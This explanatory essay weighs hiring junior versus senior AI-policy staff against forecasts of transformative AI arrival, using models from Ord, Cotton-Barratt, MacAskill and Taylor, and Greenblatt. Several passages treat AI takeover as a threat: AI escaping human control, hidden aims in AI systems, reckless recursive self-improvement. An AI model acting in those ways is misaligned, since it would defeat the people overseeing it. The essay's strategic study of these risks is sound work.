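In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked when an hour of work does the most to prevent human extinction or a comparable disaster. One reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then find that policy mattered more or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

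Four other considerations favour starting early:

- *Course setting* means finding out whether a field is heading in the right direction and turning it if it isn't. The sooner this happens, the less effort goes to waste.
- *Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in ability that take little upkeep, such as a degree or political influence. People who make these gains early have longer to use them.
- *Growth* means using effort now to have more of it later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an hour spent on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though recruiting too fast might change the movement's values or cause its collapse.
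- *Serial depth* is the number of steps that have to follow one another, as each floor of a skyscraper has to wait for the one below. Ord was least sure about this one, because the business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most.

Early research on a specific problem can easily be misdirected, because it is hard to tell far in advance what will be needed. Ord thought that such research might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while effort spent on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. Money, advocates and political influence carry much less of this risk, because people can use them for whatever proves important. He therefore wanted the movement to build these flexible resources first and leave most direct work until later.

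A junior policy hire is a flexible resource in this sense. Someone who spends 2027 learning how a ministry drafts rules can later work on rules for AI agents, chips or automated armies, and nobody has to know today which it will be. A senior official's contacts are flexible too, and she already has them, so the argument for hiring young people has to rest on self-improvement and serial depth. A 24-year-old has more years than a 50-year-old in which to use what she learns, and eight juniors with a year's experience each cannot replace one person with eight years'. Ord's doubts about serial depth were about research, and a career in government plainly takes more than a couple of years to build.

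Ord's schedule also assumed, based on the survey, that 25 to 35 years would pass before most of the risk from AI. His median date for transformative AI is now 2038. A junior who starts in January 2027 will therefore join slightly past the midpoint between the essay and that date. By Ord's original reasoning, some of the field's effort should by now be moving from recruitment to direct work, which experienced people can do sooner than juniors can.

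### What a slow project loses

In *Broad Timelines*, his essay for Forethought, Ord estimates how much value a slow project loses because transformative AI may arrive first. His slow projects include training students, building a government career, founding an organisation and finishing a PhD. His worked example is a book. It takes about five years to plan a book, sell it to a publisher, write it, publish it and wait for people to act on it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five.

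Suppose the book would be worth V if it came out in time, and nothing if AI arrived first. Its expected value is then:

0.8 × V + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8V

The book keeps 80% of its value, so it beats a quick project with no risk of being late only if it is more than 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as good. Ord once believed there was no time left for another book after *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

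Ord told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value. A project that lost 50% would have to be twice as good as the quick alternative to match it, and Ord has in mind projects with 10 or 100 times the impact. The gap between two job candidates is rarely that large. For options that take 5 to 10 years, he guesses that the one that looks best before considering AI timelines is still best about half the time after considering them. He gives no data for this and supports it only by observing that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best.

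The same calculation applies to a funder who can pay for either a junior cohort or one senior hire. If the juniors start in January 2027 and need five years to become influential, they will be ready in January 2032. On Ord's odds, the cohort then keeps about 80% of its value, so before that discount it has to be worth at least 1.25 times as much as the senior hire. If the juniors need ten years, they will be ready in January 2037, before Ord's median date. The chance that AI arrives first is therefore below one half, and a cohort worth twice as much as the senior hire before the discount would still be the better choice.

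A junior differs from a book in ways that both raise and lower the figure. She can do useful work in her first year, so she has some value even if AI arrives in 2029. But the sum counts her full value if AI arrives in February 2032, when she would have had only a month of influence, and it leaves out the chance that she leaves the field. Ord also treats arrival as the deadline, because he expects it to disrupt any plan that matures later. If governments make many of the important choices after arrival, as Leicht expects, a junior who matures after arrival loses less of her value than Ord's sum implies.

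Ord also argues that direct work on AI safety and governance is worth more today because the field probably receives less attention now than it will later. In some cases, he says, this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. This strengthens the case for the senior hire, provided she can start direct work at once.

### How much extra weight early arrival deserves

Ord got an early version of the multiplier from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and added it to the 2014 essay as a postscript. Cotton-Barratt then turned it into a model in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). In the model, preparing for early arrival again falls to people working now, and each extra unit of work tends to help less than the one before. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the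 total work on it, so doubling the total halves the value of the next unit.

He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, and asked colleagues for estimates. The value of direct work on early arrival, divided by its value for late arrival, is the product of three ratios:

- how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival (median estimate 0.22);
- how relevant today's work would be to each case (1.5);
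- how much work late arrival will eventually receive compared with early arrival (10).

The product is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so direct work on early arrival came out about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought early arrival much less likely.

He then built another model in which work mainly attracts more work, so effort on each case grows exponentially. In this model, only the odds and the amount of work each case has already had matter. The median estimate was that late arrival had received three times as much work as early arrival, which puts the value of work on early arrival at 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 of the value of work on late arrival. Work on late arrival is therefore about one and a half times as valuable.

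The inputs are thin, since only five people estimated the future work on each case, and their answers ran from 1.4 to 30. Using 1.4 instead of 10 lowers the result from 3.3 to 0.46, which favours late arrival by a factor of about two. The time periods are also outdated, since the "early" period ran until 2035. The distinction between doing the work and enlarging the workforce still holds. A senior hire who advises officials now is mostly doing the work, which favours aiming her at early arrival, while a junior cohort mostly enlarges the workforce, which favours aiming it at late arrival. The models don't compare the two hires.

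Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule can also be used to divide a budget. Suppose a funder has ten posts to divide, the chance of early arrival is 20% and of late arrival 80%, and success matters equally in both cases (the numbers are invented). The best split makes the last post for early arrival as valuable as the last post for late arrival, so 0.2 divided by the number of posts for early arrival should equal 0.8 divided by the total number that will ever be devoted to late arrival.

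| Posts other funders will add later for late arrival | Today's posts for early arrival | Today's posts for late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 |

The more help a funder expects later, the more it should concentrate on early arrival now. But in the table, a post filled in 2033 counts as a full substitute for one filled in 2027. A later research paper may be nearly a full substitute for an earlier one, but a later hire is only a partial substitute, because someone who enters AI policy in 2033 will know it much less well by 2035 than someone who entered in 2027.

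Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the best case against Ord in the comments on *Broad Timelines*. He seems to agree that forecasts should cover a wide range, but thinks most people should focus on early arrival. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Even on those odds, a five-year project keeps half its expected value, though his milestone is different from Ord's.

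Greenblatt also thinks early arrival offers more leverage. Fewer people are preparing for it, and planning is easier for a world that has changed little. Early arrival is also more dangerous, and he thinks most efforts achieve more where the danger is greater. People may reason better about something close and concrete. He expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, but thinks work aimed at late arrival would be less useful if AI comes early.

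His point about transfer holds for the simplest pair of hires. If a think tank hires a former official with 2028 in mind, she will probably still be useful in 2035, whereas a graduate it hires with 2035 in mind can do much less in 2028. But how long the official stays useful depends on what she brings. If AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the American president and the leading companies to be the same as today. By 2035, a burst bubble may have removed some of those companies, and American export controls may have pushed China into overtaking the West in chips. An official's knowledge of how Congress drafts a bill will hold its value better than her friendships in the present administration, which will lose much of theirs in January 2029.

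Greenblatt still favours recruiting newcomers. In a separate comment, he called work to bring in people who care about the long-term future "pretty underdone", and he wanted more retreats, including ones on AI safety. He was less sure about general programmes for undergraduates and school pupils. He has also encouraged people to consider jobs at the advocacy groups that lobbied against the ban on state AI laws, such as the children's safety organisation Fairplay, because these jobs can do good directly and provide experience and contacts. A junior in such a job would be somewhat useful in 2028 and more useful in 2035, which partly avoids the choice between planning for early and late arrival.

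How much more weight early arrival needs depends on how much it already gets. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoided preparing for it because nobody wants to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste of time. Ord now sees the opposite mistake among people who work on AI risk. Replying to Tremlett's (2026) *Propose a debate topic* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that the hedge against early arrival had become "more of a full-on bet". By March he was more cautious, and admitted that it was hard to know everything people were working on. He does not doubt that governments give early arrival far too little attention.

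Hiring may not follow the pattern Ord describes. Fellowships bring in many newcomers, and GovAI thinks experienced people are scarcer. A field can have too many projects that assume early arrival and still have too few senior people to carry them out.

### Preventing takeover or improving what follows

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor had already questioned the claim about leverage in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, their January 2026 note for Forethought. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The earliest is about three months before OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, though full automation is harder to achieve.

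They separate two ways of doing good. Let P be the chance that humanity avoids an AI takeover, and V the value of the future if it does. If a future after takeover counts as zero, the expected value of the future is P × V. Making it harder for AI systems to escape human control, for example, raises P, and the gain is the increase in P multiplied by V. Preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup raises V, and the gain is P multiplied by the increase in V. A given increase in either P or V is therefore worth more when the other is higher.

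MacAskill and Taylor conclude that work to prevent AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI arrives in 2 to 10 years. Direct work does best towards the early end of that range and funding towards the later end. They think work to improve the future probably has the most leverage if AI arrives in more than 10 years. By then, more people will have worked on preventing takeover and AI will probably advance more gradually, so humanity is more likely to survive and benefit from the improvements. They are unsure whether improvements become easier or harder to achieve.

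They also estimate V for each date. Each of them guessed four probabilities, assuming for each that things had gone well in the rows above it, and multiplied them.

| Condition for a very good future | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
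| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| People reflect well on their values, and groups that disagree can strike bargains | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

On Taylor's figures, the future is about 30% more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. On MacAskill's, it is about 50% more valuable. Using Taylor's figures, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point raises the expected value of the future by 0.01 × 0.21 = 0.0021 if AI arrives in 2027 and by 0.0027 if it arrives in 2035. A one-point cut in the 2035 case therefore does as much good as a cut of about 1.3 points in the 2027 case, or about 1.5 points on MacAskill's figures.

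Almost all of this gap comes from the two rows about values and reflection. Counting only the rows on concentrated power and catastrophe, 2035 is ahead by about 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers for values and reflection "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. Both think 2045 would be worse than 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but the note gives 0.14, so her gap between 2035 and 2045 should be about 75% instead of about 90%.

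MacAskill and Taylor call their work a rough research note and say that estimates made on another day could easily have put 2027 ahead, so the 30 to 50% is too uncertain to justify a funder moving money. Their more durable point is that Greenblatt's argument from danger is incomplete. A high risk of takeover gives people more to prevent, but preventing it is worth less if the surviving world is likely to go badly for other reasons.

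Greenblatt partly anticipates this. He is most sympathetic to the objection that a large share of effort should go to improving the future, and that such work has more leverage when AI comes late. He currently rejects both claims but says he is very uncertain.

### What this means for the two hires

MacAskill and Taylor think student outreach is much less valuable if AI research is automated by 2027 than if it is automated in 2035 or 2045. They think the same of supporting candidates for state or minor national office, who need time to reach more powerful posts. A junior cohort is in much the same position. If it starts in January 2027, it will have less than a year if automation comes in 2027, eight more years if it comes in 2035 and eighteen more if it comes in 2045.

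They advise people who already know the field to focus on early arrival. That advice fits some senior hires, such as a former official who has worked on AI rules, but not senior hires who are new to AI.

They advise funders, by contrast, to aim closer to 2035. This supports hiring the cohort less than it first seems to. One reason for the advice is that the AI safety community may have tens of billions of dollars, which it could not spend well by the end of 2027. A think tank with money for one post doesn't have that problem. Another is that in a slower takeoff, funders might be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers that people can keep under control, which is a reason to save money for 2035 rather than spend it on juniors in 2027.

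Compounding growth is a better argument for the cohort. MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community, from which AI safety has drawn many of its people, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, a workforce would grow to between two and six times its size in eight years, partly because people who have learned the work can teach others. MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge that the growth may not continue. It also needs mentors from the beginning, so even a funder planning for 2035 may want to start with a senior person who will train juniors.

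The right hire also depends on the kind of work. For a job on how companies test AI systems for hidden aims, which is work against takeover, the funder has good reason to want someone who can act within a few years. For a job on who may command automated armies, the leverage argument points to later dates, so a junior has longer to learn. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warned in an earlier paper that limits on who may command such armies get harder to agree on with time, so there is also a case for starting that work early.

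The best place for juniors to work also depends on when the decisive choices come. MacAskill and Taylor expect people in AI safety to lose influence over AI projects if timelines are long, because governments will take over the projects or China will move ahead. They think the people in charge of a government project would probably be harder to reach than company leaders are today, even with more years to build political connections. Ord also told Wiblin that the longer AI takes, the more likely national or international projects are to displace companies, but he sees opportunities too. For example, mass unemployment might make slowing AI down a popular policy. On either view, a funder planning for 2035 has more reason to help a junior into a ministry than into one of today's AI companies, which may no longer be in the lead by then.

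### One vacancy and the whole field

A single vacancy can't be split between planning for early and late arrival the way a budget of a hundred posts can. Ord argues that individuals and small organisations don't each have to prepare for every date, as long as somebody is preparing for each. He compares this to a town near a volcano, where some experts think an eruption could come within a year and others think it will take ten or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to build them, but the same engineer doesn't have to work on both.

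Applying this to careers, he argues that people who can achieve something now should continue, and that those with a rare chance to become influential over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. By this reasoning, the case for keeping a 24-year-old is much stronger if they have a real prospect of becoming a senior official than if their most likely future is a series of short research contracts.

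Ord also warns against choosing a plan to avoid regret. People imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work useless, but that feeling wouldn't show that the odds were bad. Funders can make the same mistake. If AI arrives in 2028, everyone will be able to see that a cohort hired in 2027 came too late. But if it arrives in 2038 and nobody has eleven years' experience of AI policy, the people who declined to hire in 2027 will probably never learn that their decision contributed to the shortage.

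So a funder with one vacancy needs to know what other funders are doing. If most of them have hired senior people for early arrival, the next post should probably go to a promising junior, even if the funder thinks AI will come soon. If most of them are paying for fellowships, it should probably go to someone who can brief a minister this year or supervise the fellows. Funders would need to share their plans, because several who notice the same gap separately may all fill it and leave another open.

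## How arrival date, length of the decision window and training time set a junior hire's value

A funder who knows what every other funder is paying for still has to judge whether a junior will be ready before the main choices are over. A simple model, which is this reference's own illustration, reduces that judgement to three numbers. Count time in years from the day the junior starts work. Let T be the arrival of transformative AI, D the number of years the decision window stays open afterwards, and m her training time. She is ready before the window closes if:

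T + D > m

A junior who starts in January 2027 and needs eight years of training will be ready in January 2035. If AI arrives in January 2030 and the window stays open for another four years, T + D is 3 + 4 = 7, and the window closes a year before she is ready. If AI arrives in January 2032 instead, the sum is 9, and she has a year to use her training. With the 2030 arrival, a window two years longer or training two years shorter would also give her a year.

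D can be negative, because Kokotajlo's point of no return may come before AI has transformed anything. If it comes two years before, D is −2.

D also depends on which event a forecast counts as arrival, so the same D should not be used with every forecast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several meanings of "timelines", including the time until AI takes over AI research, until it changes the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. If T is the date when AI takes over AI research, D includes any years between then and the arrival of AI that beats experts at everything. D is shorter if T is the later date, because those years then come before T.

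### When forecasters expect AI to arrive

In March 2026, Kokotajlo forecast when AI would equal or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. In his essay for Forethought, Ord sorts this forecast by American presidential term. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance to the current term (ending in January 2029), 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later years. His most likely year was 2028 and his median was 2030, but he also gave a 10% chance to arrival after 2050.

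Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of technological progress. His forecast is later and even wider, with a 20% chance that such AI arrives within five years, a median of 2038, and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

Kokotajlo's forecast is already out of date. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post that Kokotajlo co-wrote, calculates from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

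All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), their name for the milestone in Kokotajlo's March forecast, arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Their simple extrapolations for the superhuman researcher give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. They published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

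These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Colleagues who share a model can still disagree widely about timing. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

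Late in November, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who has long expected AI to take longer. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo put the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. In March, Ord had given Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work as 2045, so even the best-known advocate of late arrival seems to expect it sooner than he did, though the two milestones may differ a little.

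Others also shortened their forecasts. Patel used to expect superintelligence to take most of a decade. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that by mid-November he expected AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

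Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are changing their forecasts too fast. He first endorsed METR's conclusions, then re-examined them. METR measured progress in automating AI research, not whether an automated researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts at everything. People who expect late arrival usually doubt that step, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that much of Anthropic's speed-up came from extra computing power for experiments, since a company has good reason to give its researchers more of it when they become more productive.

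Tadepalli's best evidence concerns how much AI helps each researcher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. He calculates that even with a sevenfold speedup, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount to avoid going back from the newest AI to an older model. By the same calculation, that implies a speedup of about 1.3 times. The two companies may well differ, but the gap between their answers is a good reason not to treat the polls as measurements.

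Mowshowitz takes a middle position. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

The latest dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of a large panel in April and May. Its threshold for AGI is demanding. A commercial system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039,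 which makes the overall chance by 2039 roughly 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

The panel answered six months before METR's estimate, and its members have tended to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. One of the panel's answers fits this pattern. The median expert thought that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3 hours and 24 minutes, but a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. The panel's tendency to underestimate progress is a reason to expect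 AGI before 2050, but it's weaker evidence about a milestone that covers every desk job and includes a limit on cost.

### The chance of being ready in time

Kokotajlo's March forecast is the easiest to put into the model because Ord has already divided it into periods. I assume that arrivals are spread evenly within each term and that a junior hire starts in January 2027 with m = 8.

- If D = 0, she needs AI to arrive after January 2035. That is half of the 13% for the 2033 to 2037 term plus the 24% for later terms, or about 31%.
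- If D = 4, she needs it to arrive after January 2031. That is half of the 35% plus 13% plus 24%, or about 55%.
- If D = 8, she is ready in nearly every case, because a window that long would still be open in January 2035 even if AI arrived in her first week.

With m = 3 and D = 0, AI has to arrive after January 2030. The probability of that is three quarters of the 35%, plus all of the 37%, or about 63%.

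The recalculation for November puts exactly 50% before January 2029, the lowest figure consistent with what Kokotajlo told Patel, and reduces the later terms proportionally to 24%, 9% and 17%. The rows for Ord and Erdil use linear interpolation between the dates they have given. Erdil's row is the roughest because his 20% and his median refer to slightly different milestones.

| Forecast | m = 8, D = 0 | m = 8, D = 4 | m = 3, D = 0 |
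|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 31% | 55% | 63% |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | 21% | 38% | 44% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | 64% | 75% | 77% |
| Ord, March 2026 | 64% | 80% | 86% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |

If there is no decision window after AI arrives, the chance ranges from about one in five to more than four in five, depending on the forecaster. If the window lasted eight years, the choice of forecaster would not matter. People who disagree about hiring juniors may therefore be disagreeing about how long governments will have after AI arrives, even if they think they disagree about when it will arrive.

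Training time matters at least as much. On Kokotajlo's November figures, cutting it from eight years to three raises the chance from 21% to 44%, a larger increase than a four-year window gives. A funder who expects AI soon but still wants to hire juniors should look for jobs in which three years' experience is enough to affect a decision. One might be writing the technical part of a testing standard, rather than advising a minister on whether to sign a treaty.

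Even the November forecast may overstate her chance of being ready in time. If the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 65%, the top of the range that Lifland and colleagues give, her chance with m = 8 falls to about 12% for D = 0 and 22% for D = 4. She also counts as ready in these calculations even if the window closes a week after her training ends. If she needs two years in an influential post to achieve anything, her chance drops from 55% to 37% on the March forecast and from 38% to 26% on the November one. If the point of no return comes two years before arrival (D = −2), she is ready in 24% of cases on the March forecast and 17% on the November one.

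An early deadline matters much less under the panel's forecast. The panel sets such a high bar for AGI that many of the important choices might come before it exists. But even if the decision window closed five years before AGI, the junior hire would still be ready in about 80% of cases.

A deliberate slowdown would help her. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar combined the November forecasts with a panel's estimates of how long companies or governments might hold AI back, which moved the median date for TED-AI back by seven to nine months. If every arrival came eight months later, the 38% would rise to about 42%. This may understate the gain, most of which comes from a minority of cases with long delays. Oscar suggests that someone who had given a 20% chance of no TED-AI by the end of 2028 might now give 40%, which would roughly double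 the value of work that becomes useful only after that. The people who could bring about such a slowdown in 2027 or 2028 are mostly senior, so hiring experienced people now could make junior hires more valuable.

### Why early arrival probably means a short window

The table uses the same D for every arrival date. This simplification is probably wrong, because the causes of early arrival also tend to cause a fast takeoff, which leaves governments less time.

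MacAskill and Taylor give two reasons for this in their note for Forethought. First, AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips, or helping to produce more of them. These feedback loops run at different speeds, and AI will probably automate the faster ones first. An intelligence explosion in 2027 would therefore come mainly from better software, while one in 2045 would more likely depend on building chip factories. Second, AI may be hard to improve. If each gain in intelligence takes a great deal of work, money or time, AI reaches human level later and also takes longer to move beyond it.

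November's news shows how one piece of evidence can change both numbers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that METR's estimate should make people expect automated AI research sooner and also think an intelligence explosion more likely afterwards. Many people drew only the first conclusion. Davidson describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The estimate made him think the first link was much stronger than he had believed, and the other two a little stronger.

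Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures team that the loop will keep accelerating, and thinks it "could still go either way". Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the idea that more research labour hardly helps without more compute. But compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

So a funder who moved the arrival date (T) forward in November should also have shortened the decision window (D). The 38% in the table reflects only the change in T, because it still uses the four-year window from the March calculation.

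Politics may strengthen the link. The forecasters on Oscar's panel split over whether the American government would force even one month's delay. Four put the chance at 25 to 30%, and four put it at 55 to 70%. The four who gave the lower odds tended to expect AI sooner. Oscar plausibly suggests that later arrival gives governments more time to understand the problem and pass strong safety laws, though he also notes that a frightening year could make them keener to act. Similarly, if AI arrived in 2028, Ord would bet that a company had recklessly set off recursive self-improvement, which would hardly give a legislature years to think.

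The link isn't certain. An automated researcher could arrive in 2027 and then be slowed by the data shortage Tadepalli describes, which would leave years before AI beat experts at everything. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also rates very fast takeoffs as less likely than earlier versions of the model did, because a company has to train a new system before it can benefit from a better algorithm. But Halstead, one of its authors, thinks takeoffs of more than five years would be quite unlikely once AI also speeds up chip production.

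A deliberately extreme example shows how much the link between arrival date and window length can matter. Suppose the window stays open for one year if AI arrives before January 2031 and for ten years if it arrives later. The junior again needs eight years, so she is ready in January 2035. The window will have closed by January 2032 at the latest if AI arrives early, but will stay open until at least January 2041 if it arrives late. Her chance of being ready in time is therefore the chance that AI arrives after January 2031, which is about 55% on Kokotajlo's March figures.

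Now keep the same mixture of short and long windows but shuffle them at random across the arrival dates. She has a 54.5% chance of a ten-year window, and with it she is always ready. She has a 45.5% chance of a one-year window, and with it she is ready only if AI arrives after January 2034, which has a chance of 33.75%. The total is:

0.545 × 1 + 0.455 × 0.3375 ≈ 0.70

Ignoring the link between arrival date and window length would therefore raise her estimated chance from 55% to 70%. The estimate would rise from 38% to 52% on the November figures, and from about 80% to 94% on Ord's. These higher estimates are wrong because a long window helps her most when AI arrives early, which is when she is least likely to get one. If AI arrives in 2036, she is ready anyway and hardly needs the extra ten years.

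Using an average window length has the same problem. In this example, the average on the March figures is about six years, and a funder who put D = 6 into the model for every arrival date would get 72%. It is more useful to ask an expert on lawmaking how long the window would stay open if AI arrived in 2028, and then separately how long if it arrived in 2036.

### Retention, leverage and work done while training

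Being ready in time is worth nothing if she has left the field by then, and she will have done some useful work before then whatever happens. Let p be the chance that she is ready in time, r the chance that she is still in the field when her training ends, and w the value of what she does while training. Measure value so that 1 means having an influential person in place when the main choices are made. Her expected value is then:

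w + r × p

Suppose w = 0.2 and r = 0.6 (both invented), with m = 8 and D = 4. She is then worth 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.38 = 0.43 on Kokotajlo's November forecast and 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.68 on Ord's. Her chance of being ready in time is about 2.1 times as high on Ord's forecast, but her value is only about 1.6 times as high. A funder needs to know less about when AI will arrive the more useful she is as a beginner.

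The 0.2 is too high for very early arrival, because she will have done two of her eight years if the window closes in January 2029. The 0.6 should cover only people who leave AI governance altogether, because someone who leaves a think tank for a ministry may be worth more there.

Leverage changes the weights on arrival dates. On the November figures with D = 4, the junior is too late in 62% of cases, all with arrival before January 2031, and in time in the other 38%. If work on early arrival does three times as much good as work on late arrival, the cases in which she is ready get 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 3 × 0.62), or about 17%, of the total weight. If work on late arrival does one and a half times as much good instead, they get about 48%. Using these weights in place of p gives her a value of 0.30 and 0.49 respectively.

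Estimates of a junior hire's value should use the leverage she would have as an experienced official, if she becomes one, rather than her leverage as a new graduate. A funder who thinks experienced officials will achieve far more in 2028 than in 2038 has a reason to find someone already experienced now. But someone who expects the largest choices of the 2030s to concern automated armies or rights for AI systems might reasonably use a higher figure for her leverage then.

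### Seniors who stay and outsiders who come later

The 38% is the junior's chance of being ready for the window, not her chance of being a better choice than someone else. A 45-year-old senior hire who also starts in January 2027 and needs one year to learn about AI is ready in January 2028. If she stays until she turns 65 in January 2047, she is ready for every window that closes between those dates, including all those for which the junior would be ready.

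The senior's retirement gives the junior an advantage if AI arrives very late. Ord's forecast implies a 40 to 46% chance that it arrives after January 2047, depending on how one spreads the probability over the years between his median and the end of the century-long range. By then the junior will be 44 and the senior will probably have retired. But a funder who wants someone in place in 2047 doesn't need to hire this junior in 2027, because one who starts in 2035 would have twelve years' experience by then.

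The value of hiring a junior *now* therefore depends on what a funder would lose by waiting. Suppose a think tank delays the hire by four years, to January 2031. The new junior would be ready in January 2039, and with D = 4 she needs AI to arrive after January 2035. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, the chance that the junior is ready in time falls from 55% to 31%. On his November forecast it falls from 38% to 21%, and on Ord's from 80% to 64%.

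Later AI arrival makes a junior hire more likely to be ready in time, but it also makes hiring her now less urgent. Her chance of being ready is much higher on Ord's forecast than on Kokotajlo's. Postponing the hire loses about a fifth of that chance on Ord's forecast, compared with more than two fifths on either of Kokotajlo's. On the Forecasting Research Institute's dates, a four-year delay would reduce her chance very little. Waiting would also let the think tank see by 2031 whether AI had arrived and which kinds of expertise had turned out to be useful, a benefit these figures don't include.

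The case for hiring juniors early is even harder to make when the alternative is hiring experienced outsiders later. Suppose a funder waits until January 2034, then hires a trade negotiator with 20 years' experience, who spends a year learning about AI. She is ready in January 2035, the same month as the junior who started in 2027, and the funder has paid for one year of training instead of eight. If AI arrives in 2029 and the important choices are made before 2034, the funder doesn't need to hire her at all.

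A late window thus removes an objection to hiring juniors, but it isn't a reason to prefer them. To prefer them, a funder has to believe either that experienced people will be scarce in 2035 or that someone who enters the field in 2027 gains something a later recruit can't quickly acquire.

It is hard to predict how scarce good AI policy staff will be. MacAskill and Taylor expect that if AI comes late, governments, philanthropists and other institutions will have had more time to notice the risk of AI takeover and will spend more on reducing it. More money would attract more people from outside the field, so a think tank might have plenty of good applicants. It would also lead ministries, companies and think tanks to bid for the same people. If employers mostly start hiring in 2033, the only people with eight years' experience in AI policy by 2035 will be those who started by 2027.

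The value of that experience depends on the job. A negotiator can probably learn what a chip export rule contains in a few months, but she would need much longer to learn why officials chose its threshold, which companies had misled them about earlier test results, and which of the agency's current leaders once shared an office. Someone who was there would already know these things, though some of that knowledge will be out of date by 2035.

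A funder who expects a late decision window can keep the money and look for an outsider in 2034 if the post mainly requires skill in negotiation, management or drafting. Hiring a junior today is easier to justify for a post where an outsider would spend the first few years learning what had already happened.

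## How long decisions about a new technology take

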